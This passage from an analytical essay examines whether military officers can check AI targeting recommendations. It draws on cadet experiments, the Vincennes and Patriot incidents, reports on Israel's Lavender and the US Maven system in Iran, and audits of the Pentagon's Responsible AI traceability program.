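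The Israeli study may support traceability, at least where traceability extends to individual recommendations. An officer who reads that a drone filmed a raised tube at 09:40 can ask for the film. The strength of that support depends on what the participants did with the information.

Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's summary mentions a wrong recommendation or gives the size of the gap. Both describe participants' willingness to approve a strike, which is different from the ability to detect an error. Suppose the system makes 100 recommendations, 70 right and 30 wrong, and participants approve 50 without the source data and 60 with it, the same number as they approve from human analysts. The extra ten approvals would close the gap whether or not they were correct. They could all be right, which would mean that the detail had improved participants' judgment, or seven could be right and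 three wrong, the mix expected from picking at random.

The absence of automation bias is equally hard to interpret. Shereshevsky compares how people treat a machine with how they treat a human analyst. A participant who approved every strike, whoever recommended it and however weak the evidence, would show no bias toward the machine by this comparison. But that participant would still accept wrong recommendations that a careful person could have caught, which is the danger for the officer.

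The preference for intelligence from human analysts might also be reasonable. Someone who had seen a real system make mistakes, or who could question a human analyst by phone, might have good reason to trust the analyst more. People may also trust human analysts too much, in which case raising trust in the system to the same level would be a poor goal.

The same reader reports that men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful toward the enemy approved more strikes. If so, some of the variation in approvals was unrelated to the evidence about the target, and explaining the software better would not remove it.

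### Australian cadets and the labels they ignored

The third study gave participants a screen much like the officer's. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024. Each cadet played a gunner in a shelter 500 metres away, using a remote weapon to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. In clips of about 20 seconds, a stranger approached and produced a rifle, a handgun, a camera or a phone. The cadet could shoot by clicking a mouse but was supposed to do so only after positively identifying hostile intent.

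Some clips had boxes and labels that imitated Athena AI, a commercial program that recognizes objects in video. The labels were correct in a third of the clips and incorrect in another third, and the rest had none. Each cadet saw twelve clips. A longer report on the same experiments, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, explains why there were two rounds. When the labels made no difference to the first 54 cadets, the researchers suspected that the weapons had been too easy to see. They darkened and blurred the clips for the other 27, but the labels still made no significant difference:

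| Label on the clip | Correct decisions, clear video | Correct decisions, blurred video |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| None | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| Incorrect | 75.9% | 72.2% |

Cadets watching blurred video did best when the labels were wrong. This is almost certainly chance, since 27 cadets made only 108 decisions with each type of label, and each result differed from the next by only three decisions. But such a small experiment could also miss a real effect. For one set of blurred clips, the researchers' statistical model estimated that replacing an incorrect label with no label would lower the chance of a correct decision from 87 to about 70 percent, and even that difference was not statistically significant. The study rules out a very large influence, but not a smaller one that would still matter to a gunner or the person being targeted.

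Correct labels did not significantly improve the cadets' decisions, although the cadets had room to improve. In the first set of clips, the stranger carried either a rifle or an oddly shaped camera. With clear video, a stranger in military clothing and an incorrect label, the modelled chance of a correct decision was 94 percent for the rifle but only 32 percent for the camera. A wrong decision about the camera meant shooting an unarmed person. These figures are hard to reconcile with the conclusion by Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues that cadets tended to hesitate before firing.

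Cadets were also very confident, even when they were wrong, and more confident with blurred video than with clear video. Many thought the labels had affected them. With blurred video, 45 percent of responses about incorrect labels reported a negative effect, although the decisions showed no significant effect. The cadets' reports are weak evidence about what influenced them, as were the explanations people gave for picking a face they had not picked.

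Dobos and colleagues offer several explanations for the result. The briefing had warned cadets that labels could be wrong, so some may have decided to ignore them all. People also tend to prefer what they see themselves to second-hand information, and familiar methods to new ones. The cadets had relied on their eyes all their lives, and the software was new to them. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues add that many cadets stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake, and that the clips gave them plenty of time to look for themselves.

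Armed forces have to tell operators that a detector makes mistakes, and the Pentagon's weapons directive requires training on where a system fails. But if a general warning leads people to ignore every label, the system doesn't help them and they keep making their own mistakes. If warned that the software often confuses cameras with rifles, a gunner would at least know when to double-check. The study did not test such a specific warning, and its labels came without reasons or confidence scores.

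### Automation bias or algorithm aversion?

Lawyers and ethicists often assume that soldiers will defer to AI recommendations until human approval becomes a formality. Shereshevsky objects that they repeat this assumption without evidence and overlook research showing that people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high. Dobos and colleagues similarly object that both optimists, who expect AI to improve soldiers' decisions, and pessimists, who expect it to corrupt them, take for granted that soldiers will pay attention to it.

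ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) urges Congress to require a minimum of human involvement in decisions to use lethal force. Such a law would achieve little if operators approved every recommendation, while operators who distrusted every recommendation would keep real control but waste much of what a good detector could offer.

Wood blames the USS Vincennes's attack on Iran Air Flight 655 on overconfidence in the combat system. Kahn and colleagues cite the attack as an example of algorithm aversion because, in their account, the system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew rejected its output. The case is hard to classify as either overconfidence or algorithm aversion, since the crew may have trusted the technology in general and still misread or rejected this particular output.

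The three military studies disagree less than they seem to, because they measured different things:

| | Kahn and colleagues | *Black Box Warfare* | Dobos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236 US cadets | 2,015 Israeli personnel | 81 Australian cadets |
| Decision | Friendly or enemy aircraft | Approve a strike or not | Shoot or not |
| Wrong advice | Half of it | None reported | Half of the labels |
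| Explanation | None | More detail in some versions | None |
| AI compared with | Human analyst | Human analysts | No label |
| Main result | Cadets followed less wrong advice than the public | More approvals on human intelligence, until detail closed the gap | No significant effect of labels |

Only the Israeli study found that participants trusted an AI less than a human source. The West Point cadets treated the two about equally. The Australian cadets neglected the labels a machine had supposedly produced, but the study did not include a human adviser, so it does not show whether they would have paid more attention to a colleague's notes on the screen.

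Cadets in the American and Australian studies also had good reason to stick to their own opinions, because the advice was right only half the time. A cadet who can identify 77 percent of aircraft alone would identify only 50 percent by always following such a teammate. If the teammate were right 90 percent of the time, ignoring it would lower the cadet's accuracy by 13 percentage points compared with following it. Participants did not know these rates in advance, but the Australians who stopped trusting the labels after a mistake had judged them correctly. Behavior that looks like aversion in such an experiment may be an appropriate response to bad advice.

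A good detector would probably also produce more automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with software that is consistently highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varies. Someone who has seen 95 good alerts in a row has little reason to examine the next one closely. An experiment where half the advice is wrong keeps people unusually alert, so the West Point figure of 8.3 percent may well be too low for officers who use a reliable system.

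Participants in those two studies could also see the evidence themselves, like the reviewer with the drone picture. The American cadets had a picture and a guide, and the Australians had video. The Americans also answered before seeing any advice, a procedure that reduced overreliance in some civilian experiments. Their results are encouraging for an army that gives its officers independent evidence and makes them look at it first. These results do not predict what an officer would do with only the detector's cropped, already labeled image.

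Surveys of senior officers give some idea of what would make them willing to use AI. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The survey used a conjoint design, in which respondents judge imaginary systems whose features vary at random, so that researchers can estimate how much each feature matters. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, which describes Lushenko's approach, reports nine features. They covered how the military uses the AI, what results it produces and who oversees it.

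Officers trusted AI more when its purpose was not lethal, when it was more precise, when humans kept some control and when there was international oversight. They weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the mission's success. Lushenko argues that this contradicts the claim that service members defer to machines uncritically.

The survey shows that these officers have sensible views about which systems deserve trust. But it did not ask anyone to find an error, and an officer with sensible views can still miss one, especially when tired. Lushenko acknowledges that trust in AI may amount to relying on it too much.

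The evidence so far gives little support to the claim that soldiers will inevitably approve whatever software recommends. Cadets can resist bad advice when they can see the target, and Israeli personnel did not prefer the machine to human analysts. But the evidence also gives little support to the claim that automation bias is a minor problem in targeting, because the two studies that included wrong advice did not pressure participants to approve it and used machines too unreliable to earn much trust.

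### Fatigue, volume, orders and months of use

The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and the Australian session took about 20. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues point out that real operations can last for hours and that their cadets did not have time to get tired. Some cadets complained that the 20-second clips felt too long. An officer near the end of a night shift might be too tired to compare the shape of a wing or a tank with a guide, and might be more willing to accept the software's answer than at the start. The researchers recommend longer, more crowded scenarios with less time to decide.

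The number of targets also affects how carefully people check each one. The West Point cadets considered only ten aircraft, so they had no reason to rush one decision to reach hundreds of others. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests that automation bias, pressure to approve large numbers of targets and fatigue probably combined to produce the hurried checks that journalists have reported in Gaza. An experiment without that pressure and fatigue cannot measure the combined effect of all three.

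A large volume of recommendations can also outweigh any aversion to them. Shereshevsky imagines a human process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day. Suppose officers approve 90 percent of the human analysts' targets but only half that share of the system's:

Human process: 100 × 0.90 = 90 strikes a year

AI system: 50 × 365 × 0.45 = about 8,200 strikes a year

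An experiment would correctly classify these officers as averse to the algorithm, even though they would approve about 90 times as many strikes. Shereshevsky worries about such an increase even if every target is lawful, because the law of war permits attacks on military targets but does not require them. Armed forces have often held back partly because they could not find or attack every target, and faster software removes some of that restraint.

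Orders can also affect how people use an algorithm, but participants in these studies decided alone, with no superior waiting for an answer. Kahn and colleagues warn that standard procedures might instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who then approved a wrong target would be following orders and might show no personal bias. Training individuals to be more skeptical would not help much, because the mistake would lie in the procedure. Kahn and colleagues suggest testing this with teams.

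Participants also had to respond to every item, and in the West Point rounds without advice they gave one answer and moved on. The studies therefore could not measure errors of omission, such as a cadet who had grown used to alerts overlooking an aircraft that the AI had failed to mention.

The Australian cadets lost trust in the software after one visible mistake, but they had used it for only a few minutes. An officer who used a launcher detector every day for months might learn to distrust it over gravel and rely on it over sand, if someone reported which alerts had been wrong. Without those reports, the officer might get used to approving its alerts.

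## The record of systems used in war

Operators in real wars face the fatigue, orders and deadlines that the experiments with cadets left out. Wartime cases are harder to interpret, because nobody planted the errors or kept a control group. But one can still ask what the operators saw, how much time they had, what independent evidence was available, and whether investigators could later work out why the system advised what it did. In the oldest cases the systems followed fixed rules, so any failure of judgment had little to do with opaque models.

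### The USS Vincennes

On July 3, 1988, the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later, the cruiser fired two missiles at the airliner. According to the Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, the captain decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after learning that the aircraft might be a threat.

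Kahn and colleagues treat the USS Vincennes's 1988 attack on Iran Air Flight 655 as a case of a crew overruling the ship's Aegis combat system. In the Navy's slightly different account, Aegis recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a transponder code that airliners use, but the crew had to identify it. One crew member reported a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, which probably came from a military plane on the ground at Bandar Abbas. Others called out that the aircraft was descending toward the ship. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude, so operators had to read it from a small display.

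The crew looked for independent evidence. They sent radio warnings, which the airliner did not answer. They also checked a timetable of commercial flights but missed Flight 655, which had left 27 minutes late. The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, tracked the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat.

Investigators could reconstruct most of this because Aegis had recorded its data on tape. The tapes showed the aircraft climbing steadily, although several of the ship's crew remembered it descending. Investigators attributed the difference largely to stress and to the crew's expectation of an attack. A large, clear altitude reading might have corrected the mistake in time.

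### Patriot batteries in Iraq

On March 23, 2003, a US Patriot air-defense battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq and killed both men aboard. A British military inquiry found that the Patriot's software had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew saw what appeared to be such a missile coming toward them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

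The battery's crew had little information beyond the software's classification of the Tornado. The aircraft did not answer the battery's electronic identification signal, probably because its transponder had failed. The battery's full communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not easily compare their screen with a wider picture of air traffic. The inquiry also found that the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the Tornado's changing course would probably have led the software to reclassify it.

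Ten days later, another Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile, killing its pilot. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, later pointed out that real targets had been rare. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. The two aircraft they shot down were a tiny share of the sorties but 18 percent of the eleven engagements.

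Investigators could explain why the software mistook the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile because engineers had written the rule it used. The rule defined these missiles broadly enough to cover the many models in use around the world, and a fast, descending jet could fit that definition. An engineer could read the definition and narrow it, which nobody can do directly with the parameters of a neural network.

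An earlier Patriot failure is even easier to reconstruct. In February 1991 a battery at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, failed to fire at an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. Congress's General Accounting Office traced the failure to the computer's clock. It counted tenths of a second, but could store the number 0.1 only approximately, and lost about 0.000000095 seconds with every tick. The battery had been running for around 100 hours:

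Ticks: 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000

Clock error: 3,600,000 × 0.000000095 = 0.34 seconds

A Scud travels more than 500 metres in that time, so the radar looked for it in the wrong part of the sky. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), specialists already knew about the loss of precision and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. The paper attributes the failure to a disconnect between the Army's users and the software contractors. The case shows that a system can fail its operators even when engineers understand it, if nobody passes that knowledge on.

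CNAS's *Patriot Wars* (2017), by the Army engineering psychologist John Hawley, puts more emphasis on training. It criticizes the Army for drilling crews in routines when they needed the expertise to supervise an automatic system. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis and concludes that organizations can use the same technology in very different ways. Doctrine, training and certification can each build in automation bias. CSET thinks efforts to reduce that bias can succeed but cannot rule out accidents. The crew of the Vincennes, for example, killed 290 people even though they did not defer to Aegis.

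### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's Gospel and Lavender use newer methods, and much less is publicly known about them. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Lavender reportedly rates how likely a person is to belong to an armed group.

The best-known figures about Lavender come from an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, published in April 2024 in *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that the army had relied heavily on Lavender early in the Gaza war and that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. The officers' main check was to confirm that the person was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their military wings. The army reportedly adopted the system after a check of a sample of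 several hundred people found it right about 90 percent of the time.

If that sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong to the groups. A check on sex would have caught few of them. Suppose that among 1,000 people the system flags, 100 are wrong, and ten of those are women:

Before the check: 900 / 1,000 = 90% right

After the check: 900 / 990 = 91% right

The officers in this account had independent evidence from listening to the target's voice. But what they listened for hardly helped them tell right flags from wrong ones, so more time would have improved the result only if they had used it to examine other evidence.

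The Israeli military denied the central claim, telling the *Guardian* that it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. The existence of such rules does not show that analysts followed them, and the accounts of six officers are not enough to establish what happened across the whole army.

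Kahn and colleagues, citing a December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation, think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike were probably incorrect. They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. Jon Lindsay, a former US Navy intelligence officer, similarly argues in an essay republished by Georgia Tech (2026) that lax rules of engagement probably contributed more to civilian deaths in Gaza than automation bias did.

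People choose the confidence score required to flag someone, and that choice can matter more than anything a reviewer does. Suppose 2,000 people score above 0.9 and 95 percent of them are militants, while another 3,000 score between 0.7 and 0.9 and 75 percent of them are. A commander who lowers the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 raises the number of wrongly flagged people from 100 to 850, without any change to the software or the reviewers.

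If commanders had knowingly accepted many errors, an officer who approved targets quickly might have been following policy rather than deferring to a machine. Both explanations can be true, because an army that tolerates errors gives its officers little reason to check. No public evidence shows how much each contributed.

*Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) divides verification into three parts, which helps in working out what an officer should have checked. Legal qualification establishes what kind of person the law allows an army to attack, classification establishes whether a particular person is of that kind, and identification or location establishes who and where that person is. Video of a man entering a building may confirm his location without providing any evidence that he belongs to an armed group. A reviewer could therefore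 check a target carefully and still miss the machine's mistake in classifying him.

Investigators outside the Israeli military cannot reconstruct why Lavender flagged a particular person. They would need the data it had about that person, as well as the software version and the threshold in use at the time. Israel has not published these.

### Maven and the first day in Iran

The United States has said more about its use of AI in the war against Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that senior officials said they relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Maven, built by Palantir, grew out of the project the Pentagon was funding in 2020 to find targets in drone video. It now also analyzes data from satellites, radars and intelligence reports. Brian Hudson's *America's AI War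 Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) puts the number of US strikes in Iran at 13,500 and reports that Maven supported almost all of them.

"Supported" could mean that Maven found a target, ranked it, matched it with a weapon or only displayed it on a map. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes software that lets staff plan strikes by clicking, dragging and dropping, and finish hours or days of work in minutes.

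The role of Claude, a language model inside Maven, is equally unclear. Its maker, Anthropic, has been in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military may use it. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Lindsay writes that it helps planners sort information and decide on targets and priorities. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* makes the strongest claim, that Maven with Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) reports that the military has publicly confirmed using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift through data.

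Sources also differ on what the figure of 1,000 counts. Lindsay quotes the *Washington Post* as saying that US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, whereas The Decoder reports that the software suggested about that many. If both figures were exact and described the same list, people would have approved every target the software suggested. More likely, both reports use the same round number loosely, and neither gives the number of suggestions people refused.

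Either way, the number gives a rough idea of the workload. A day has 86,400 seconds, so one person approving 1,000 targets would have 86 seconds for each. More reviewers would have more time:

| Reviewers working at once | Average time per target |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds |
| 10 | 14 minutes |
| 20 | 29 minutes |
| 100 | 2 hours 24 minutes |

These figures assume that one person reviews each target and that reviewers work around the clock. If every target needed two people's approval, the times would halve. The Pentagon does not appear to have published how many people did this work in Iran. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match, with twenty people, the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Twenty people on duty at once would have had about half an hour of staff time per target,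 rather than 86 seconds. At the same pace, the 2003 cell would have had 48 hours of staff time per target.

Averages can also be misleading because armed forces prepare many targets before a war. If analysts had studied most of the 1,000 targets for months, a short final check of those might have been reasonable. Reviewers would then have needed to focus on new targets and on old ones whose surroundings had changed.

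Reviewers have good reason to check Maven's output. According to Air Force Times, data the Pentagon provided for a 2024 Bloomberg report showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. The software has probably improved since then, but these figures suggest that a person with the original image and enough time could have corrected many of its errors.

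A person can correct a recommendation only if they know it needs correcting. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate its results (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their warning is plausible for the opening day in Iran, but that day's workload is not enough to confirm it.

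### The school in Minab

On that first day, a US missile apparently struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab, beside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, most of them children. Other counts range from more than 150 to about 180, and nobody has published a final one.

Most of what is known about the cause of the strike concerns old data. According to Middle East Eye, the *New York Times* reported that officers at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information. The school had once been part of the military site. By the time of the strike, satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and public information identified it as a school, as Semafor reported. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a *Washington Post* report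 in which two Israeli officials said that US forces had not discussed or cross-checked the target with Israel's military.

An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier. The Decoder, summarizing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that investigators found the analyst's note had never reached the people planning the strike because the military's systems did not exchange the information. Semafor's sources blamed people rather than AI. They said reviewers working from the old information had little reason to doubt that the area was a military target.

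The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes a more damaging CNN report from July, in which three sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly warned officials to recheck the old intelligence and that officials had ignored the warnings for "expediency". This does not necessarily contradict Semafor, because a reviewer might see that a file was years old and still not know that it omitted a school. But the warnings would have been a good reason to ask for a new satellite image before approving the strike.

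If CNN's sources are right, the software provided the kind of information about data sources that the Pentagon's "traceable" principle describes, and people could have acted on it without understanding a neural network. A date on a file and an order to stop until someone had checked the site could have saved the school. A faithful explanation of how a model ranked the target would probably have included the same outdated description of a naval base.

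The public evidence does not establish that AI selected the school. Officials told the *New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Given Hudson's figure, Maven probably had some part in the strike, but it could have done no more than display coordinates people had already chosen. Software might also have ranked the target highly or merged old files without exposing a conflict between them. These possibilities remain even if the strike resulted from human error, because software can help people act sooner on a mistake they made with old data. Amnesty International has asked investigators to examine how AI may have contributed at each step.

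In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that a US strike on a school building in Iran was a war crime, because US forces had knowingly accepted a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. The mission said the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was present and had not adequately verified it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission also concluded that the missile had hit its intended target. The central problem was therefore the decision to strike the building, not the missile's accuracy. The White House and State Department rejected the report.

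The people reviewing targets also had fewer specialists in protecting civilians to call on than before. A Pentagon program begun in 2022 had called for real-time mapping of where civilians were, but the Trump administration ended it in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm shrank from ten people to one. A current map of schools would have been the kind of independent evidence this target needed, but nobody has shown that the missing staff would have reviewed the target.

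The military's investigators have probably reconstructed much more than they have published. According to KEYT, a California television station, they submitted their findings to Central Command in April, and an official attributed the later delay to failures that went back years. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October the Pentagon was planning to withhold its report until after the midterm elections (Common Dreams, 2026, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*).

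### Lawful strikes in large numbers

Shereshevsky's worry about a flood of lawful targets would remain even if the recommendations were accurate and the reviewers careful. He developed the argument with Yuval Shany, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem.

The law's proportionality test does little to limit total harm because it applies to one attack at a time. Suppose every strike on a minor weapons store is expected to kill one civilian, and an officer correctly judges each strike proportionate. At 100 strikes a year, the expected toll is 100 civilians. At 50 a day, it reaches 1,500 in a month, which might horrify the people who wrote the rule even though every strike passed the test. A commander could reply that destroying another store brings less advantage as the enemy runs out of weapons, so later strikes should fail the test, but this protects civilians only if somebody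 keeps reassessing the advantage.

Shereshevsky describes two possible changes to the law. One would presume that a strike planned with such a system is illegal if expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. The other would allow strikes that harm civilians only against high-value targets. An invented list of 1,000 proposed strikes shows how much a threshold could achieve:

| Expected civilian deaths per strike | Strikes | Total expected deaths |
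|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 0 |
| 2 | 150 | 300 |
| 10 | 50 | 500 |

A threshold of five would block 5 percent of the strikes but prevent 500 of the 800 expected deaths. However, it would depend on honest estimates, and software often produces the estimates too. Shereshevsky also warns that a defending army might respond by moving more of its forces among civilians.

He presents this as theory, not an empirical finding, and leaves open whether armies without such systems would cause much less destruction. In a bitter war, they might attack as many targets as their analysts could find. Still, he identifies a limit of individual judgment, which is that an officer who sees one target at a time cannot decide whether the army should be attacking so many.

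More strikes also mean more errors at any given error rate. If one in a thousand of the 13,500 strikes in Iran had hit the wrong target, there would have been 13 or 14 such strikes. A new system could halve the error rate and still cause more mistakes if it more than doubled the number of strikes. For example, 100 strikes with a 10 percent error rate would hit ten wrong targets, but 1,000 strikes at 5 percent would hit fifty.

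### What reporters and investigators can find out

Journalists learned of the ignored warnings in the Minab case and the rapid approvals in Gaza from people with direct knowledge. Such sources can reveal that a practice existed, but usually not how common it was. They may also have reasons to blame software or to protect it. An official who blames the Minab strike on human error may be correct, but that explanation also protects a system on which the Pentagon now depends.

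Memory is unreliable even when witnesses are honest. Without the Aegis tapes, investigators might have believed the Vincennes crew members who remembered a descending aircraft. For a modern system, an equivalent record would include the image or report the reviewer saw, any warnings, the time spent on each screen, the decision and the exact version of the model. Investigators could then rerun the launcher detector with parts of the image covered to test what had driven its score. A language model is harder to examine this way because it may give a different answer when rerun, so investigators would also need the text it originally produced.

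Even a complete record would not show what the reviewer was thinking. A reviewer who spent twenty seconds on a target might have compared it with a new drone picture, and one who spent half an hour might have been waiting for a superior's approval. Review time is a useful warning sign, but it is more informative to know whether the reviewer opened any independent evidence.

Inquiries also usually begin after a disaster, so they seldom count the bad recommendations that people stopped. If US officers refused 5,000 of Maven's suggestions in Iran and most of those were wrong, the school would be a terrible exception in a process that often worked. If they refused only fifty, they might have been approving almost anything, or the suggestions might have been very good. Investigators could distinguish these cases only if they knew how many of the approved and refused targets were real.

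An army could measure how often reviewers approve false targets by adding known ones to their queue during exercises, much as airports test baggage screeners with artificial images of weapons. If reviewers approved 40 of 100 false targets, commanders would know before any real strike that the reviewers' approval was a weak safeguard.

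## How far the Pentagon has put traceability into practice

The "traceable" principle is a single sentence, so a team building a launcher detector needs more detailed instructions about what to record. The Pentagon wrote such instructions between 2021 and 2023 as part of Responsible AI, its program for putting the 2020 principles into practice. In 2026 auditors found much of that program unfinished, and by then Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had redefined "Responsible AI".

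### From a memorandum to checklists

In May 2021 Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks issued a memorandum with six tenets for Responsible AI, covering governance, warfighter trust, the product and acquisition life cycle, requirements, the workforce, and cooperation with industry, universities and allies. Most of them concern how the Pentagon organizes its work. Under the requirements tenet, for example, an army ordering a launcher detector should include the principles in its specification, along with the accuracy it wants.

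The tenet on warfighter trust comes closest to addressing the officer's problem. Hicks wanted training for users and a testing framework that included real-time monitoring, user feedback and "algorithm confidence metrics". A confidence metric describes a single recommendation, but the officer already has one, the "92%", and cannot tell from it why the box is there.

In June 2022 the Pentagon published its Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, which divided the tenets into 64 tasks, called lines of effort, and assigned them to different offices. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, the Pentagon expected Responsible AI to speed up adoption because people hesitate to use systems they do not trust. That expectation gave program offices a practical motive to document their work,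 but it also treated hesitation as a problem to solve, even though officers are sometimes right to hesitate over a system's recommendation.

Two sets of instructions turned the tenets into questions for individual projects. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, published guidelines in November 2021 with worksheets for planning, developing and deploying a system. The planning worksheet covers five subjects:

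| What the team must establish | A possible entry for the launcher detector |
|---|---|
| The task, how to measure success, and a baseline | Find more launchers per hour than analysts working alone |
| Who owns the data, where it came from and whether it is relevant | Satellite pictures, all from missile sites in China |
| Who will use the system and who is responsible for the mission | The officer at the command post and the commander |
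| What harm the system could do, and how likely it is | A strike on a fuel truck mistaken for a launcher |
| How to find and correct errors, and how to roll the system back | Reload March's network if April's performs badly |

One of the five entries covers rolling back, which is more useful than an off switch because the staff could return to a version they knew instead of losing the detector. But all five describe the project as a whole, and none would record why the detector drew a particular box.

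The Pentagon's AI office released the Responsible AI Toolkit in November 2023. The toolkit guides teams through a six-stage assessment that includes a stage called "Log for Traceability". A thorough log could preserve the image, the score and the network version behind every alert, which investigators would need to rerun the detector after a bad strike. But the log would not contain the reason for an alert unless the team also ran a test on each one, such as covering the gravel, and stored the result.

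### What the auditors found

GAO published its review on October 14, 2026. It had surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon, including the Army, Cyber Command and the Defense Intelligence Agency, about one AI project each. One official answered for each project. Some of the projects identify targets automatically, and others process surveillance or help with tactical decisions. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the main answers:

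| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Do any of the project's requirements align with the Responsible AI tenets? | Four said none did |
| Will anyone continuously monitor its outputs after deployment? | Seven yes, three did not know |
| Has the office identified risks in operational use? | Six yes, four no |

Monitoring matters most to the officer, because an army can discover that a detector fails on gravel only if somebody checks its alerts after it enters service. The four officials who had identified no risks are also a concern, because any detector can fail in operation and probably nobody had looked for any risks yet.

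Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, noted in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that some of the projects were at an early stage. This reasonably explains gaps in monitoring, since a team with no working detector may not have planned how to monitor it. It is a weaker explanation for gaps in requirements, which a project team normally writes near the beginning. Czyz also noted that the tenets come from a memorandum, not a formal department instruction, so a team that ignored them was not breaking a rule.

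The survey is too small to describe the whole department, and GAO warned against using it that way. The AI office counted 378 AI projects in February 2026 and thought the true number was higher, so the survey covered fewer than 3 percent of them. Even if GAO had picked the ten projects at random, a result of four in ten would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent. Each answer also depends on what one official knew. An official might say that no requirement matched the tenets even though the engineers had kept excellent records, or that the requirements did match when nobody was following them.

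GAO's administrative findings are firmer because they come from the AI office's own officials and records. In April 2026, nearly four years after the Pathway was released, 29 of its 64 lines of effort were incomplete. By February, the Responsible AI Division, which supports the program across the department, had filled three of its ten authorized posts. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) also reported this staffing figure. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the remaining posts during a reorganization.

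The council that coordinates Responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), officials from four parts of the Pentagon said they ran into problems during that time that coordination would have helped solve. Air Force officials, for example, had trouble getting practices from other parts of the department while building their own oversight system. The Marine Corps reported that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. A launcher detector would probably run on a classified network, so its team might not be able to use the tools where they work.

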